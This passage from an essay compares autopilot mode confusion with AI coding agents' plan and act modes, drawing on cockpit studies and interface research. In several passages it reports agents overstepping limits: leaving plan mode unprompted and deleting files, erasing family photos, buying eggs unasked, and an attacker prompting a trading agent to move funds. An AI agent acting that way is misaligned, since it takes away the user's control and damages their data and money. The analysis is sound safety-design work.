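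Cursor's staff called the mismatch between the rejection and the switch the most valuable part of the report. They said they were already tracking similar cases but could not give a date for a fix. In the meantime, they recommended turning off automatic mode switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to replies, which they admitted was "a bit of a hack". That workaround requires users to remember the mode every time they answer a question, which is what people who make mode errors fail to do.

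In other cases the user typed nothing. *AI implementing plans without acceptance* concerns a November 2025 version of Cursor. The user had asked the agent to save a plan to a file, walked away while the agent was writing, and came back to find that it had tried to carry out the plan. When asked why, the agent quoted an instruction the user had never written. It began "Implement the plan as specified, it is attached for your reference" and ended by telling the agent not to stop until every task was complete. The user later reproduced the problem with a made-up project about a metro network. Cursor's staff called it a confirmed bug and said the unexplained text made it a high priority.

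The same instruction appears in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, about a slightly later version. This user was also away from the desk, and came back to almost 50 new files and, by their own account, deleted files and lost data. The wording was identical in both users' sessions, so it probably came from a template in the application rather than being generated by the model, although the staff replies don't settle this. The post includes a long analysis of the cause, which the agent wrote at the user's request. Its main theory, that the plan-writing tool had automatically approved a plan, is a guess. Staff replied that the team knew about the problem and was working on it.

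Neither of these users made a mode error, because neither gave any input. A more prominent "Plan" label would not have helped, because nobody was there to see it.

Cursor's staff gave a more general explanation in *Plan mode: How to prevent Cursor from switching to agent mode automatically?*, a thread about a January 2026 version. Plan mode in that version had all of the agent's tools enabled, so whether the agent planned or acted depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages. It also lacked the setting, present in Baumgarten's later version, that was meant to block the switch to agent mode.

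### Other ways a mode can change

Smaller complaints about coding agents fit the same three sources that Sarter and Woods found in cockpits.

| Source of the change | In an aircraft | In a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User input with a side effect | A lower altitude target starts an open descent | The shortcut for sending a message also turns on plan mode |
| Conditions outside the system | The roll mode changes after wake turbulence | A request to enter plan mode expires while the user is away |
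| The system's own logic | The autopilot changes mode to avoid an unsafe configuration | The agent returns to asking for approval after a check blocks several actions |

In *Cmd+enter forces plan mode*, a user wanted the agent to act, but the shortcut kept producing plans. Staff promised a fix in the next stable version. Two other complaints involve timeouts. *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, about a version from February 2026, describes an agent that offers to plan first, but if the user doesn't respond, the offer eventually disappears and the agent does the work without a plan. In a later thread, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, staff explain that requests to switch mode expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window at the time, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, so a rejection in the log may only mean that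 the user was looking at something else.

The system can also end up in a different mode from the one the user chose. In *Agent mode coming on without approval* (2025), a user had set Cursor to start in its read-only Ask mode, but it sometimes restarted in agent mode. In *Agent reporting in plan mode when chaining requests*, a user queued one request in plan mode and another in agent mode, and the agent was still in plan mode when it reached the second. Staff called this a known issue. A queued request runs some time after the user chooses its mode, so even a user who checks the label before pressing Enter can be wrong about which mode the request will run in.

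Some automatic changes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is an indirect mode change, and it could surprise someone who had left the agent to work overnight. But it reduces what the agent can do without permission, so the likely result is a delay.

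Some users want automatic switching. In *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore* (2026), a user asked for a change while in plan mode and was annoyed that the agent could not make it, because Cursor "should know when user is requesting action". Staff thought the user had probably once clicked "Never" or "Don't ask again" on a prompt, after which Cursor silently rejected every switch. At the time, no menu could undo that choice. This user also misunderstood what plan mode would do, but the agent did nothing instead of creating unwanted files.

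Nearly all of these reports concern one product, but that may only reflect how active its forum is. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complains that the agent twice began carrying out a plan the user was still refining. Someone replied that "Planning" in Antigravity only means the agent thinks harder before responding. If that is right, no mode changed, and the name misled the user.

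The forum posts establish that agents do leave plan mode uninstructed, since the maker confirmed one of the bugs and explained why others were possible. They don't show how often this happens, because people post when something has gone wrong and nobody has counted the sessions in which plan mode worked. The Commission of Investigation, by contrast, could divide its incidents by flying hours. Several posts may also describe the same bug.

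### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Airline pilots have training, a colleague in the next seat and a continuous view of what the aircraft is doing. Most people who use an agent have none of these, which suggests they will find unexpected mode changes harder to handle than pilots do.

The gap in training may be smaller than it looks. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots some basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. The Commission of Investigation cites an estimate that pilots need about 800 flying hours before they clearly understand what they do and don't know about a modern aircraft. The Strasbourg captain had a fifth of that. His co-pilot quickly noticed that they were turning too tightly, but neither was watching the descent, so having a second pilot helped only with the turn, which both were watching.

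An autopilot's rules for changing mode can be bewildering, but they are fixed, so a pilot can learn them and an engineer can write them down or check them with Rushby's method. When a switch depends on how a language model interprets a message, the user has no fixed rule to learn. Practice may teach them which phrases are risky, but a new model could make that knowledge obsolete. Some of Sarter and Woods's remedies, such as giving people a better mental model of the automation, therefore help less here unless ordinary software controls the switch.

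The larger difference is that people using agents are often not watching. The 737's pilots missed their mode change, but they were in their seats when the controller called. People often use agents so that they can do something else, which one commenter in the thread about expiring requests calls "the only reasonable way to work". Cockpit researchers worry most about busy periods, when a crew has too much to monitor, but the two worst incidents on Cursor's forum happened while nobody was watching.

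A coding agent that has finished its plan, however, can usually sit idle until the user returns. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the pilot thinks, so some mode must always control it, and a pilot who has set a target altitude wants the autopilot to level off without being asked again. There is therefore much less reason to let the system change its own mode at the handoff than in a cockpit, at least when the change would give the agent more power to act. Snowflake documents a compromise for its coding tool, where the agent can propose leaving plan mode once the plan is ready.

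Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. Cursor's staff advised users to save their work often in version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, and to plan on a separate branch so that they could easily discard unwanted edits. For users who do this, 50 unexpected files are a nuisance, but others may lose some of their work. An email to a supplier is closer to the aircraft's descent, because the damage may be done before the user notices.

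An agent that stays in plan mode until someone approves the plan can still cause an error of omission. If the office assistant finishes its plan on Wednesday evening to cancel Friday's delivery, and the user doesn't look at it until Friday afternoon, the lorry will already have come. The agent therefore needs a way to reach the user before the deadline.

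## Whether people track the mode they are in

The accident near Strasbourg and the complaints about Cursor show that people can lose track of a mode, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers have to watch people during ordinary work and compare what those people know with what the system is doing. Several teams have tried this with airline pilots in simulators.

### False labels in a 747

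One team from NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois, including Nadine Sarter and Boeing's Randall Mumaw, studied ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each pilot made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as second pilot, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The pilots then took a test of how well they understood the automation. Mumaw (2000) described this set-up in *What's it doing now?*, before the team had analysed its data.

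A 747-400 shows its modes as short labels on the pilot's main flight display, and a green box surrounds each new label for about ten seconds. In one study, researchers replaced a label three times during each flight with one that made no sense at that stage, such as the wrong climb or descent mode, for several minutes. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that 11 pilots looked at the first false label and 10 at each of the other two. A pilot called out the mode as wrong in only one of those 31 cases. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) gives the number who looked as 10 to 12 each time, but also reports only one detection.

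This result is weaker than it sounds because the false labels had no effect on the aircraft, which kept climbing or descending as it should. A pilot who noticed an odd label could see from the other instruments that nothing was wrong, and may have decided the label wasn't worth mentioning.

In the same flight, air traffic control also changed the cruising altitude. When the pilot entered the new one, the automation switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point. This was the same kind of indirect mode change that caught out the pilot at Bangalore. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine looked at the mode label during the cruise but did not change the mode. The other seven either never looked at the label or looked at it while the eye tracker was losing data.

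Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why. At least nine of the sixteen who missed the problem had looked directly at the evidence.

### Unchecked mode changes

The 747 team also recorded whether pilots looked at a label within 20 seconds of a real mode change. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker did the same in a 2006 study. Their six two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles between flights. The table gives the results of both studies as Mumaw and colleagues report them.

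| Study | Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 747, 20 pilots | Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| 747, 20 pilots | Automatic, expected | 31% |
| 747, 20 pilots | Automatic, less expected | 40% |
| 737, 12 pilots | All changes with usable data | 40% |

The 747 pilots were least likely to look at the mode changes they had least reason to expect. This fits Sarter and Woods's account of when pilots check the display, but the differences are small. In the 737 study, it made no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation had changed the mode.

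These percentages are not error rates, because a pilot who has just pressed a mode button is usually right to think the mode has changed. But the captain near Strasbourg may have forgotten to press the button or pressed the wrong one, and looking at the label should catch a slip like that.

According to Sarter, the pilot flying the 737 checked 56 percent of the mode changes and the other pilot checked 65 percent. The overall figure of 60 percent lies between the two, so it seems to describe the average pilot rather than the crew. If the two pilots missed changes independently, both would miss about 15 percent of them (0.44 × 0.35). The true share is probably higher, because the same busy moments distract both pilots. Someone working alone with an agent has no second person to check the mode, so the figure for one pilot is the closer comparison.

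Airlines often train pilots to call out each mode change so that both pilots know the current mode. The 737 crews made 146 call-outs for 521 mode changes. In 114 of those call-outs, the pilot spoke before looking at the label. The pilot was then stating the mode they believed was active, but the other pilot may hear such a call-out as a report of the actual mode. A product that made people type or say the mode before each request could have the same problem.

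Rosenkrans writes that 30 to 40 percent of highlighted mode changes "go undetected", a figure that probably also comes from the 747 study. He took it from a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Mumaw, both of Boeing, who attribute it only to Boeing research. The range matches the results in the table, and Mumaw worked on both the study and the paper. If the data are the same, "undetected" is the wrong word, because the eye tracker recorded only where pilots looked. Some pilots may have known about a change without looking at the label, and others looked at it without taking it in.

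How closely people watch the mode seems to depend a good deal on the task and on whose job it is to watch. The 747 pilots spent about 2.5 percent of their time looking at the mode display. Sarter also summarises a 2015 study by Dill and Young, in which ten airline crews flew a series of approaches, many complicated by bad weather or faulty equipment. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode labels for about 12 percent of the flight, and the pilot who was not flying looked at them every four seconds on average.

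Most of these data are more than ten years old, and some are more than twenty. But Mumaw writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that the interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little and that mode confusion still contributes to safety events. He blames economics for the lack of change, since a new display brings certification risk and extra training costs.

### The experiment behind "11 of 12"

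*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes an experiment in which pilots called out the settings they wanted and an experimenter acting as co-pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the pilot asked for a flight path angle and the experimenter selected vertical speed, so the automation did not change mode by itself. Rosenkrans also repeats an account of this experiment, but in that version researchers triggered mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed well off their intended path.

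Johnson and Pritchett based their simulator study on the Strasbourg accident. The simulator had the same two modes, the same two-digit window and no ground proximity warning. They told the pilots that the study was testing a head-up display, a glass screen in front of the windscreen that shows flight data. This kept the pilots' attention on finding the runway and away from the panel that showed the mode.

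| What the pilot did | Pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Noticed at once and asked for the correct mode | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took manual control about 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Took no action before hitting the ground | 4 |

The six pilots who acted late had already lost more height than the aircraft at Strasbourg did before it hit the mountain. Johnson and Pritchett's summary gives seven, but the counts add up to 12 only with six. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed well off the approach path, although the abstract gives 10.

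Only one of the twelve pilots worked out that the mode was wrong, although the rate of descent and the rising speed worried them all. Some asked for speed brakes, as the captain near Strasbourg had done. Others asked for a shallower angle, not realising that the aircraft was no longer following an angle. One attributed the steep descent to the flight path angle mode he thought he was in. Two noticed the mode labels, but only after acting.

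The experiment made this mistake unusually easy to make. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and flight path angle mode was new to them. Johnson and Pritchett expect that a real co-pilot would have helped the pilots recognise the problem sooner. The experiment had only twelve pilots and one staged error, so it can't be used to estimate how often pilots make this mistake in service.

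The set-up is still closer to an agent product than Rosenkrans's version of it. The pilot asked for a setting in words, the co-pilot entered it, and the pilot trusted that the request had gone through. None of the twelve pilots checked the co-pilot's selection. A user who tells an agent "only plan this for now" and carries on is in much the same position.

### Looking, noticing and understanding

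An eye tracker can show that a pilot's eyes rested on a mode label. To use the label, the pilot must also take it in and know what that mode will do next. A failure at any of these steps can leave a person with the wrong idea of the system, but researchers need a different kind of evidence to detect each one.

| Failure | Example from the cockpit | With the office assistant | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
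| Not looking | A pilot doesn't look at the label in the 20 seconds after a change | The user types a request without looking at the mode label | Eye tracking |
| Looking without noticing | A crew checks the flaps and doesn't see that the setting is wrong | The user's eyes pass over "Act" while they think about suppliers | Asking what the label was |
| Noticing without understanding | A pilot sees the cruise mode but doesn't realise that it will prevent the descent | The user knows that plan mode is on but not whether the assistant can send email in it | Asking what will happen next |

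Mumaw and Billman cite a real case of the flap example, the crash of Spanair flight 5022. The crew visually checked the flaps before take-off and missed the incorrect setting. Mumaw and Billman connect this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else or don't expect it. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a "gorilla" walking through it.

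A pilot may also look at the display without taking in what it shows, because they are thinking about a holiday or a family problem or listening to a complicated radio message. Pilots can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it, though this works better for a moving altitude scale than for a small label whose letters have changed.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which failure occurred. The nine 747 pilots who looked at the cruise mode and didn't change it may not have registered the label, or may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. The researchers tested the pilots' understanding partly to distinguish between these explanations.

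A more direct method is to stop people and ask. Sarter describes a 2001 study in which Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots six times during a simulated flight and asked them to recall what the instruments showed. The pilots were accurate about altitude, speed and position. They were much worse at recalling the modes, and often knew that some mode was engaged but not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the things they remembered correctly. The sample was very small, and the 777 pilots were using a desktop simulator of a 747. Still, the study is better evidence about mode awareness than the larger eye-tracking studies, because it tested what the pilots knew.

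Pilots can manage while paying so little attention to the mode labels partly because they watch speed, altitude and attitude, which show what the aircraft is doing in any mode. If the mode is wrong, they can often tell from the altimeter, though perhaps late.

An agent user usually has no instrument like a pilot's altimeter to reveal a mode error. While the office assistant is searching files and writing a message to the suppliers, the screen may look much the same in plan mode and act mode, and the user might see no clear difference until the message has been sent. People who ignore the mode label therefore take a bigger risk with an agent than the pilot studies alone would suggest, at least when its actions are hard to reverse.

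### What 695 incidents leave out

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents involving AI agents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, allowing an incident to belong to more than one. They also classed the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in every step, or high if the agent worked alone between the points where the user was involved.

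Two of the 12 categories relate to mode awareness. The first, "limited visibility", covers 38 incidents in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. Half of them occurred at high autonomy. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another, an attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and prompted it to move funds. Nobody saw the waiting instructions until the agent had transferred about $106,200 in cryptocurrency out of the wallet.

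"Boundary violation" is much larger, with 261 incidents. In these, the agent did more than the user thought they had delegated, or accessed something the user didn't know it could access. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

That purchase could have been a mode error, if the journalist thought Operator could only search. He might equally have known that it could buy things and expected it to ask first, or to understand that "find" doesn't mean "buy". The summary of the incident fits all three explanations. Wang and colleagues sensibly coded only what the source reports could support and did not infer what people had been thinking, so no category in the taxonomy corresponds to a mistaken belief about the mode.

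The 261 boundary violations also include cases other than agents taking unwanted actions. Of these violations, 170 happened at low autonomy. In one case, which a mode label would not have prevented, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

Cars with partial automation raise the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. On his fatal trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. This figure doesn't show whether he had lost track of what the car was doing, misunderstood what Autopilot required of him, or knew the requirement and ignored it. Andre and Degani's story about the cruise control has no measurements, but it is more informative on this point because the driver could explain what he had forgotten.

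An error rate needs a count of errors and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. The databases have no record of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 38 visibility incidents could have come from a hundred thousand sessions or ten billion. The count of errors is incomplete as well:

- Wang and colleagues excluded cases without an actual failure or harm. A user who asked only questions while wrong about the mode would never appear.
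- People report what is dramatic. Fifteen years of lost photographs reached a database, but an email sent a day early probably would not.
- The search missed some relevant incidents. When the researchers checked 280 records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the remaining records would contain about 205 more.
- Reports rarely document approval settings or background execution consistently, so the mode itself is often missing from the record.

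Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative size of their categories. But the incidents do show that users of deployed agents sometimes could not see what the agent was doing or how far its access went, and that some found out only after the damage was done.

### Asking agent users at the right moment

The pilot figures are a poor substitute for measurements of agent users. Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing estimate that a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, steering and climb or descent, whereas most agent products have a handful. That should make an agent's mode easier to track, but most agent users lack a pilot's training. Neither the study of plan mode in Excel by Kumar and colleagues nor the incident taxonomy measured mode awareness.

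A probe experiment like the one by Diez and colleagues would measure it. With the office assistant, it could work as follows.

1. Participants spend an hour on realistic office work with a simulated mailbox. Some tasks call for drafts and others for real actions. The briefing doesn't mention modes, because participants who know the purpose of the study will watch the label.
2. The mode changes in several ways during the hour. Sometimes the participant switches it, sometimes approving a plan switches it, and sometimes the software does so while the participant is busy with something else.
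3. At unpredictable moments the screen goes blank and three questions appear. Which mode is active? What would happen if you typed "Cancel Friday's delivery" now? What could the assistant do without asking you? Other questions, such as which supplier wrote last, help to disguise the purpose.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the log, which records the actual mode and permissions at that moment.
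5. Near the end, the software switches to act mode with its normal label showing, and the next task is to prepare a cancellation for a manager to review. The researchers see whether the participant checks or changes the mode before typing.

Studies should score the question about the mode separately from the questions about its effects. Someone who correctly answers "plan" but thinks the assistant can't send email, when it can, has noticed the mode but doesn't understand what it allows. Eye tracking could then distinguish people who never looked at the label from those who looked but didn't take it in.

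The last step matters because Mumaw and Billman regard an appropriate action as perhaps the best evidence of awareness. They also warn that artificial tasks can give people a reason to monitor things they would otherwise ignore, and a participant who has answered two questions about the mode may start watching for a third. To check for this, a second group could do the same work without being interrupted by questions. If that group did much worse on the final task, the questions probably made the first group more careful.

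Asking people afterwards would be simpler but less reliable. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, most of the pilots who acted did so soon after a height reading appeared on the head-up display at 500 feet. Only one of them mentioned the reading in the debriefing.

The overall share of correct answers could also mislead. If the assistant is in plan mode for 80 percent of the questions, a participant who always answers "plan" will score 80 percent but be wrong every time the assistant can act. The researchers should therefore report how often people believe they are in plan mode when act mode is on, separately from the reverse, because the first mistake can lead to an unintended email while the second usually just delays an intended one.

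If the dangerous belief occurred about 10 percent of the time, a study would need roughly 384 questions asked while act mode was on to estimate its frequency to within three percentage points. At six such questions per person, that means 64 participants, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Estimating the rate of mode errors also requires measuring how often a mistaken belief about the mode leads to an unwanted action. Suppose, for illustration, that users wrongly believe they are in plan mode for 10 percent of their requests, and one in five of those requests would trigger an unwanted action. Mode errors would then make up 2 percent of all requests, or an average of one a day for someone who makes 50 requests a day.

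## What mode cues achieve

A mode cue is any visual, audible or tactile signal that indicates which mode is active. When people lose track of a mode, designers often strengthen the cue with a bigger label or a brighter colour. In the 747 study, pilots failed to look at about a third of mode changes even though a green box highlighted each one, which gives some reason to doubt that stronger cues help. But the study only observed pilots using an existing display. To measure how much a cue helps, researchers have to change the cue and keep the task the same.

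### A tone on every keystroke

Monk studied mode errors in 1986 with a computer game. *Providing a Structured Method for Integrating Non-Speech Audio into Human-Computer Interfaces* (Brewster, 1994) describes the game in detail. Players ran a chemical plant with five reactors that slowly used up their oxygen, and lost if any reactor ran out. To top one up, a player typed the reactor's five-digit number in one mode, then switched modes and typed an amount. Typing an amount when the game expected a reactor number, or the reverse, counted as a mode error.

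In Monk's experiment, every keystroke made a sound. One group of players heard a high tone when entering a reactor number and a low tone when entering an amount, while the other heard the same tone in both modes. The players who heard two tones made a third fewer mode errors, rather than just correcting them faster. Monk attributed this to a better general awareness of the modes.

Monk chose sound because people often aren't looking at the part of the screen that shows the mode. A touch typist may be reading a source document, and a slower typist may be watching the keyboard.

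With a reduction of a third, the hypothetical agent user who makes one mode error a day would still make nearly five a week. The effect for agents could be larger or smaller, because Monk put his players under time pressure to provoke errors, and they had to change mode for every top-up.

A keystroke tone might suit a chat box better than a text editor. The tone sounds only after the user has pressed a key, and in an editor like Bravo the first wrong key may already have taken effect. A chat box does nothing until the user presses Enter. If the act-mode tone sounds on the first letter of "Cancel Friday's delivery", the user has the rest of the sentence to notice it.

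### A pink screen and a foot pedal

Sellen and colleagues compared a visual cue with a physical one in their simplified vi editor. Half of the 24 participants were experienced vi users, and half had never used it. Each participant did the editing task in four ways, switching modes with the keyboard or a foot pedal, with or without a screen that turned from white to dark pink in text mode. With the keyboard, they pressed "i" to start entering text and Escape to stop. They held the pedal down to enter text and released it to move the cursor.

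Throughout the task, a second computer interrupted the participants every three to six seconds with a beep and a number, and they had to click the matching button before going back to the document. They therefore kept returning to an editor whose mode they might have forgotten, much as an agent user does after answering a phone call.

Both cues reduced mode errors, but most of the variance in error counts across people and conditions had other causes. The switching method explained 11.0 to 15.6 percent of the variance, and the screen colour 4.1 to 4.8 percent. The lower figure in each range comes from the conservative count, which leaves out extra presses of Escape. These percentages don't measure how many errors the cues prevented.

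The pedal explained about three times as much of the variation as the colour, but Sellen and colleagues warn that this result depends on which pedal and colour the experimenters choose. A flashing screen might have worked better, though it might also have distracted people. But turning the whole screen pink is a much stronger cue than a small label or a change of cursor, so the researchers expect subtler visual cues to do worse.

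After an interruption, people also took their first action in the editor sooner with the pedal than with the keyboard. The pink screen made no significant difference to that delay. It prevented some errors but did not measurably shorten the time people needed to work out which mode they were in.

### Experts were no safer than novices

The experienced vi users finished faster than the novices but made more mode errors on average, although the difference in errors fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them said they were used to keeping track of the mode in their heads, but both cues reduced their errors.

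Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can risk making errors because they correct them so quickly. Novices have to be more careful, and the researchers often saw them checking the screen colour after an interruption. The pink screen helped novices even when they had the pedal, but it was redundant for experts with the pedal.

If that explanation is right, experience with one agent could prepare users poorly for another. A programmer who keeps everything in version control can undo most unwanted edits in seconds and has little reason to check the mode first. The habit of not checking would be dangerous with an office assistant that can email suppliers.

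The experts' habit of pressing Escape as a precaution was useful after an interruption, because they could be sure of the mode without checking what it had been.

This works because Escape always leads to the same mode. A command that always selects plan mode could serve the same purpose in an agent product. A key that cycles through modes can't, because pressing it in plan mode takes the user out of plan mode, so a user who is unsure of the current mode has to read the label first.

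### Why holding the pedal helped

People felt the pedal but saw the pink screen, which competed with the text for their attention. The pedal also left their fingers free for typing. Sellen and colleagues suspected that the pedal's benefit came instead from people having to keep pressing it to stay in text mode.

A second experiment tested this with 15 vi experts and no pink screen. They used the keyboard, the original pedal and a latching pedal, which they pressed and released once to enter text mode and again to leave it. If the benefit came from using a foot, both pedals should have reduced errors by a similar amount.

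People made fewer mode errors with the held pedal than with the latching pedal or the keyboard. On the conservative count, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. It produced fewer errors than the keyboard on the liberal count, but that count includes precautionary presses of Escape, which have no equivalent on the latching pedal because an extra press changes the mode. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the held pedal best. The most common complaint was that the latching pedal was tiring, because people often kept a foot hovering over it.

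Sellen and colleagues conclude that user-maintained modes, which last only while the user keeps doing something, prevent errors better than system-maintained modes. Raskin calls user-maintained modes "quasimodes", and Rose had earlier called them "spring-loaded modes" in *Inside Macintosh*. O'Reilly's *Quasimodes* contrasts the Shift key, which works only while someone holds it, with Caps Lock, which stays on until someone presses it again.

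O'Reilly's page goes too far when it also claims there is "no chance" that such a mode will be unexpected. Novices must still have made some mode errors with the held pedal, because the pink screen reduced them further. The held pedal also produced more timing errors between hand and foot, with 18 in the second experiment compared with two for the latching pedal.

The experiments don't establish whether people benefited from the effort of pressing or only from a sensation they couldn't ignore. Sellen and colleagues propose testing this by applying pressure to a person's arm while a mode is active. If the sensation is enough, an agent on a phone could make the phone vibrate as the user types in act mode, but if the effort is essential, the user would have to hold something down.

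### Five properties of a cue

Sellen and colleagues describe mode cues along five dimensions:

- **Sense.** People may see the cue, hear it or feel it.
- **Timing.** A proactive cue is available before the user acts. A reactive cue, such as Monk's tone, comes only in response to an action.
- **Duration.** A sustained cue lasts as long as the mode, and a transient one is brief.
- **Avoidability.** People can easily ignore a colour but not the pressure of a pedal.
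- **Maintenance.** Either the user or the system keeps the mode going.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton expected sustained, hard-to-ignore, user-maintained cues to work best, but they isolated only the effect of user maintenance in an experiment. Brewster classes the pink screen they used as a mode cue as avoidable, because participants were busy looking at the text. A designer might expect a whole screen of pink to demand attention, so these properties can be hard to judge in advance.

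The table applies the five dimensions to cues that a chat product could use. None of the experiments involved an AI agent, so these ratings are inferences.

| Cue | Sense | When the user gets it | How long it lasts | How easy it is to ignore | What maintains the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label on a toggle | Sight | Before typing | As long as the mode | Very easy | The software |
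| Coloured border around the text box | Sight | Before typing | As long as the mode | Fairly easy | The software |
| Send button that reads "Plan" or "Run" | Sight | Before sending | As long as the mode | Hard when clicking it, very easy when pressing Enter | The software |
| Tone on each keystroke in act mode | Hearing | While typing | A moment, but it repeats | Hard, unless the computer is muted | The software |
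| Key that the user holds down to send a request for action | Touch | While sending | Until the user lets go | Hard at first | The user |

The toggle label is probably the weakest cue, because the user has to look away from the sentence to read it. A larger display might help. Brewster describes work by Scott and Findlay in which people edited faster when status information took up more of the screen. Their most prominent version filled the entire top and bottom rows, which is more space than most chat products could spare.

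A coloured border is closer to what the user is looking at, but users learn little from a colour that is always there. Brewster argues in his analysis of Caps Lock that only the unusual mode needs a signal. A red border in act mode would follow that advice for an agent that normally plans. Replit and CoCo Desktop start in their act modes, so the border would be red most of the time and users would probably stop noticing it.

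A send button that reads "Plan" or "Run" shows mouse users what is about to happen, because they have to look at the button to click it. But many people send messages by pressing Enter and would never see the label. The product could show them the same word beside the text cursor, though this would add some clutter.

Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but a constant tone would be a poor reminder. Buxton (1990) explains in *Using our Ears* that people stop noticing a steady sound until it changes, as when a washing machine stops. A steady tone could therefore announce a mode change but wouldn't keep the user aware of the mode. Brewster expects a sustained sound that demands attention to become annoying very quickly. For Caps Lock, he prefers a beep on each keystroke while the lock is on, which is close to Monk's design. Even that might be too much in a shared office.

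The held key has the best experimental support, though it comes from a task quite unlike using an agent. Sellen and colleagues recommend user-maintained modes for short, frequent tasks that interrupt a longer one, and sending an email while planning is such a task. The office assistant could stay in plan mode by default and send an email only if the user held a key while pressing Enter. Releasing the key would return the assistant to plan mode, so permission to act would not carry over to the next request. A mistimed release would usually produce a plan instead of an email, which is the safer error.

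A user can't hold down a key throughout a longer job, such as an hour-long website rebuild, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. The key could still start the job, but it would then work more like the latching pedal. After a month of use, holding the key might also become an automatic part of sending any message. The first experiment was too short to test this, at no more than about an hour and a half. A designer should also avoid shortcuts that people already use to send messages in other programs, or some users would trigger act mode without thinking.

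### What the aviation rules require

The US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1329(i) requires airliners to indicate the current mode of their autopilots, automatic thrust controls and flight directors, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions" (*Flight guidance system*, eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations). An armed mode is one that the system is ready to enter when the right conditions arise. A reversion is an automatic change back to another mode. Under the same rule, "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication."

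That prohibition predates most of the automation it now covers. The FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977) contained almost the same sentence. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal for the present rule, quotes a similar one for autopilots that can follow navigation equipment. These earlier US rules required an indication of the current mode but did not mention armed modes or changes between modes.

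The likely reason for the prohibition is that a switch shows only what the pilot selected. If the system doesn't accept the selection, or later changes mode by itself, the switch may stay where it was. For the 737 crew who flew 70 degrees off course, a switch still set to heading select would have reinforced their mistaken belief that this mode was active.

In its 2004 proposal, the FAA traced the new rule to a study by US and European specialists, who heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type they examined. The study was prompted mainly by a 1994 crash at Nagoya that killed 264 people after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. The crash and the specialists' findings are evidence of a serious problem, but they don't measure how well the required cues solve it. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems*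 (2006), also covers other autopilot hazards. The FAA calculated that the whole rule would justify its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, and acknowledged that it might not have prevented the earlier ones.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) gives manufacturers more detailed advice. The display should show as simply as possible what the system is doing, what it will do next and what its target is. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and different colours. It should also be apparent when a mode the pilot has selected fails to engage.

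The FAA recommends briefly drawing attention to an armed mode when it becomes active, for example with a box or flashing for ten seconds. It reserves sounds for special cases. It asks for a clear signal of an internal change only when the change matters to the pilot, and cites altitude capture, the brief phase that surprised the captain in Rushby's example. The FAA acknowledges that a mode label may not be enough, especially when the crew is busy, and recommends an alert if missing the change could be dangerous.

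A ten-second highlight is useful only if someone sees it, and an agent's user may be away for an hour. A better model is the FAA's advice that if automatic thrust control disconnects by itself, the visual warning should remain until the crew cancels it. An agent that has moved from plan mode to act mode could likewise leave a notice on the screen until the user responds. The notice is no substitute for waiting for approval before switching modes, because the agent may have sent an email that can't be recalled by the time the user sees it.

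### What a toggle leaves out

A toggle between "Plan" and "Act" is a selector switch, but it can also be a valid indication of the mode if the software updates it from the actual state of the session. If it shows only what the user last clicked, it may not match the actual mode, which is the weakness that aviation regulators object to.

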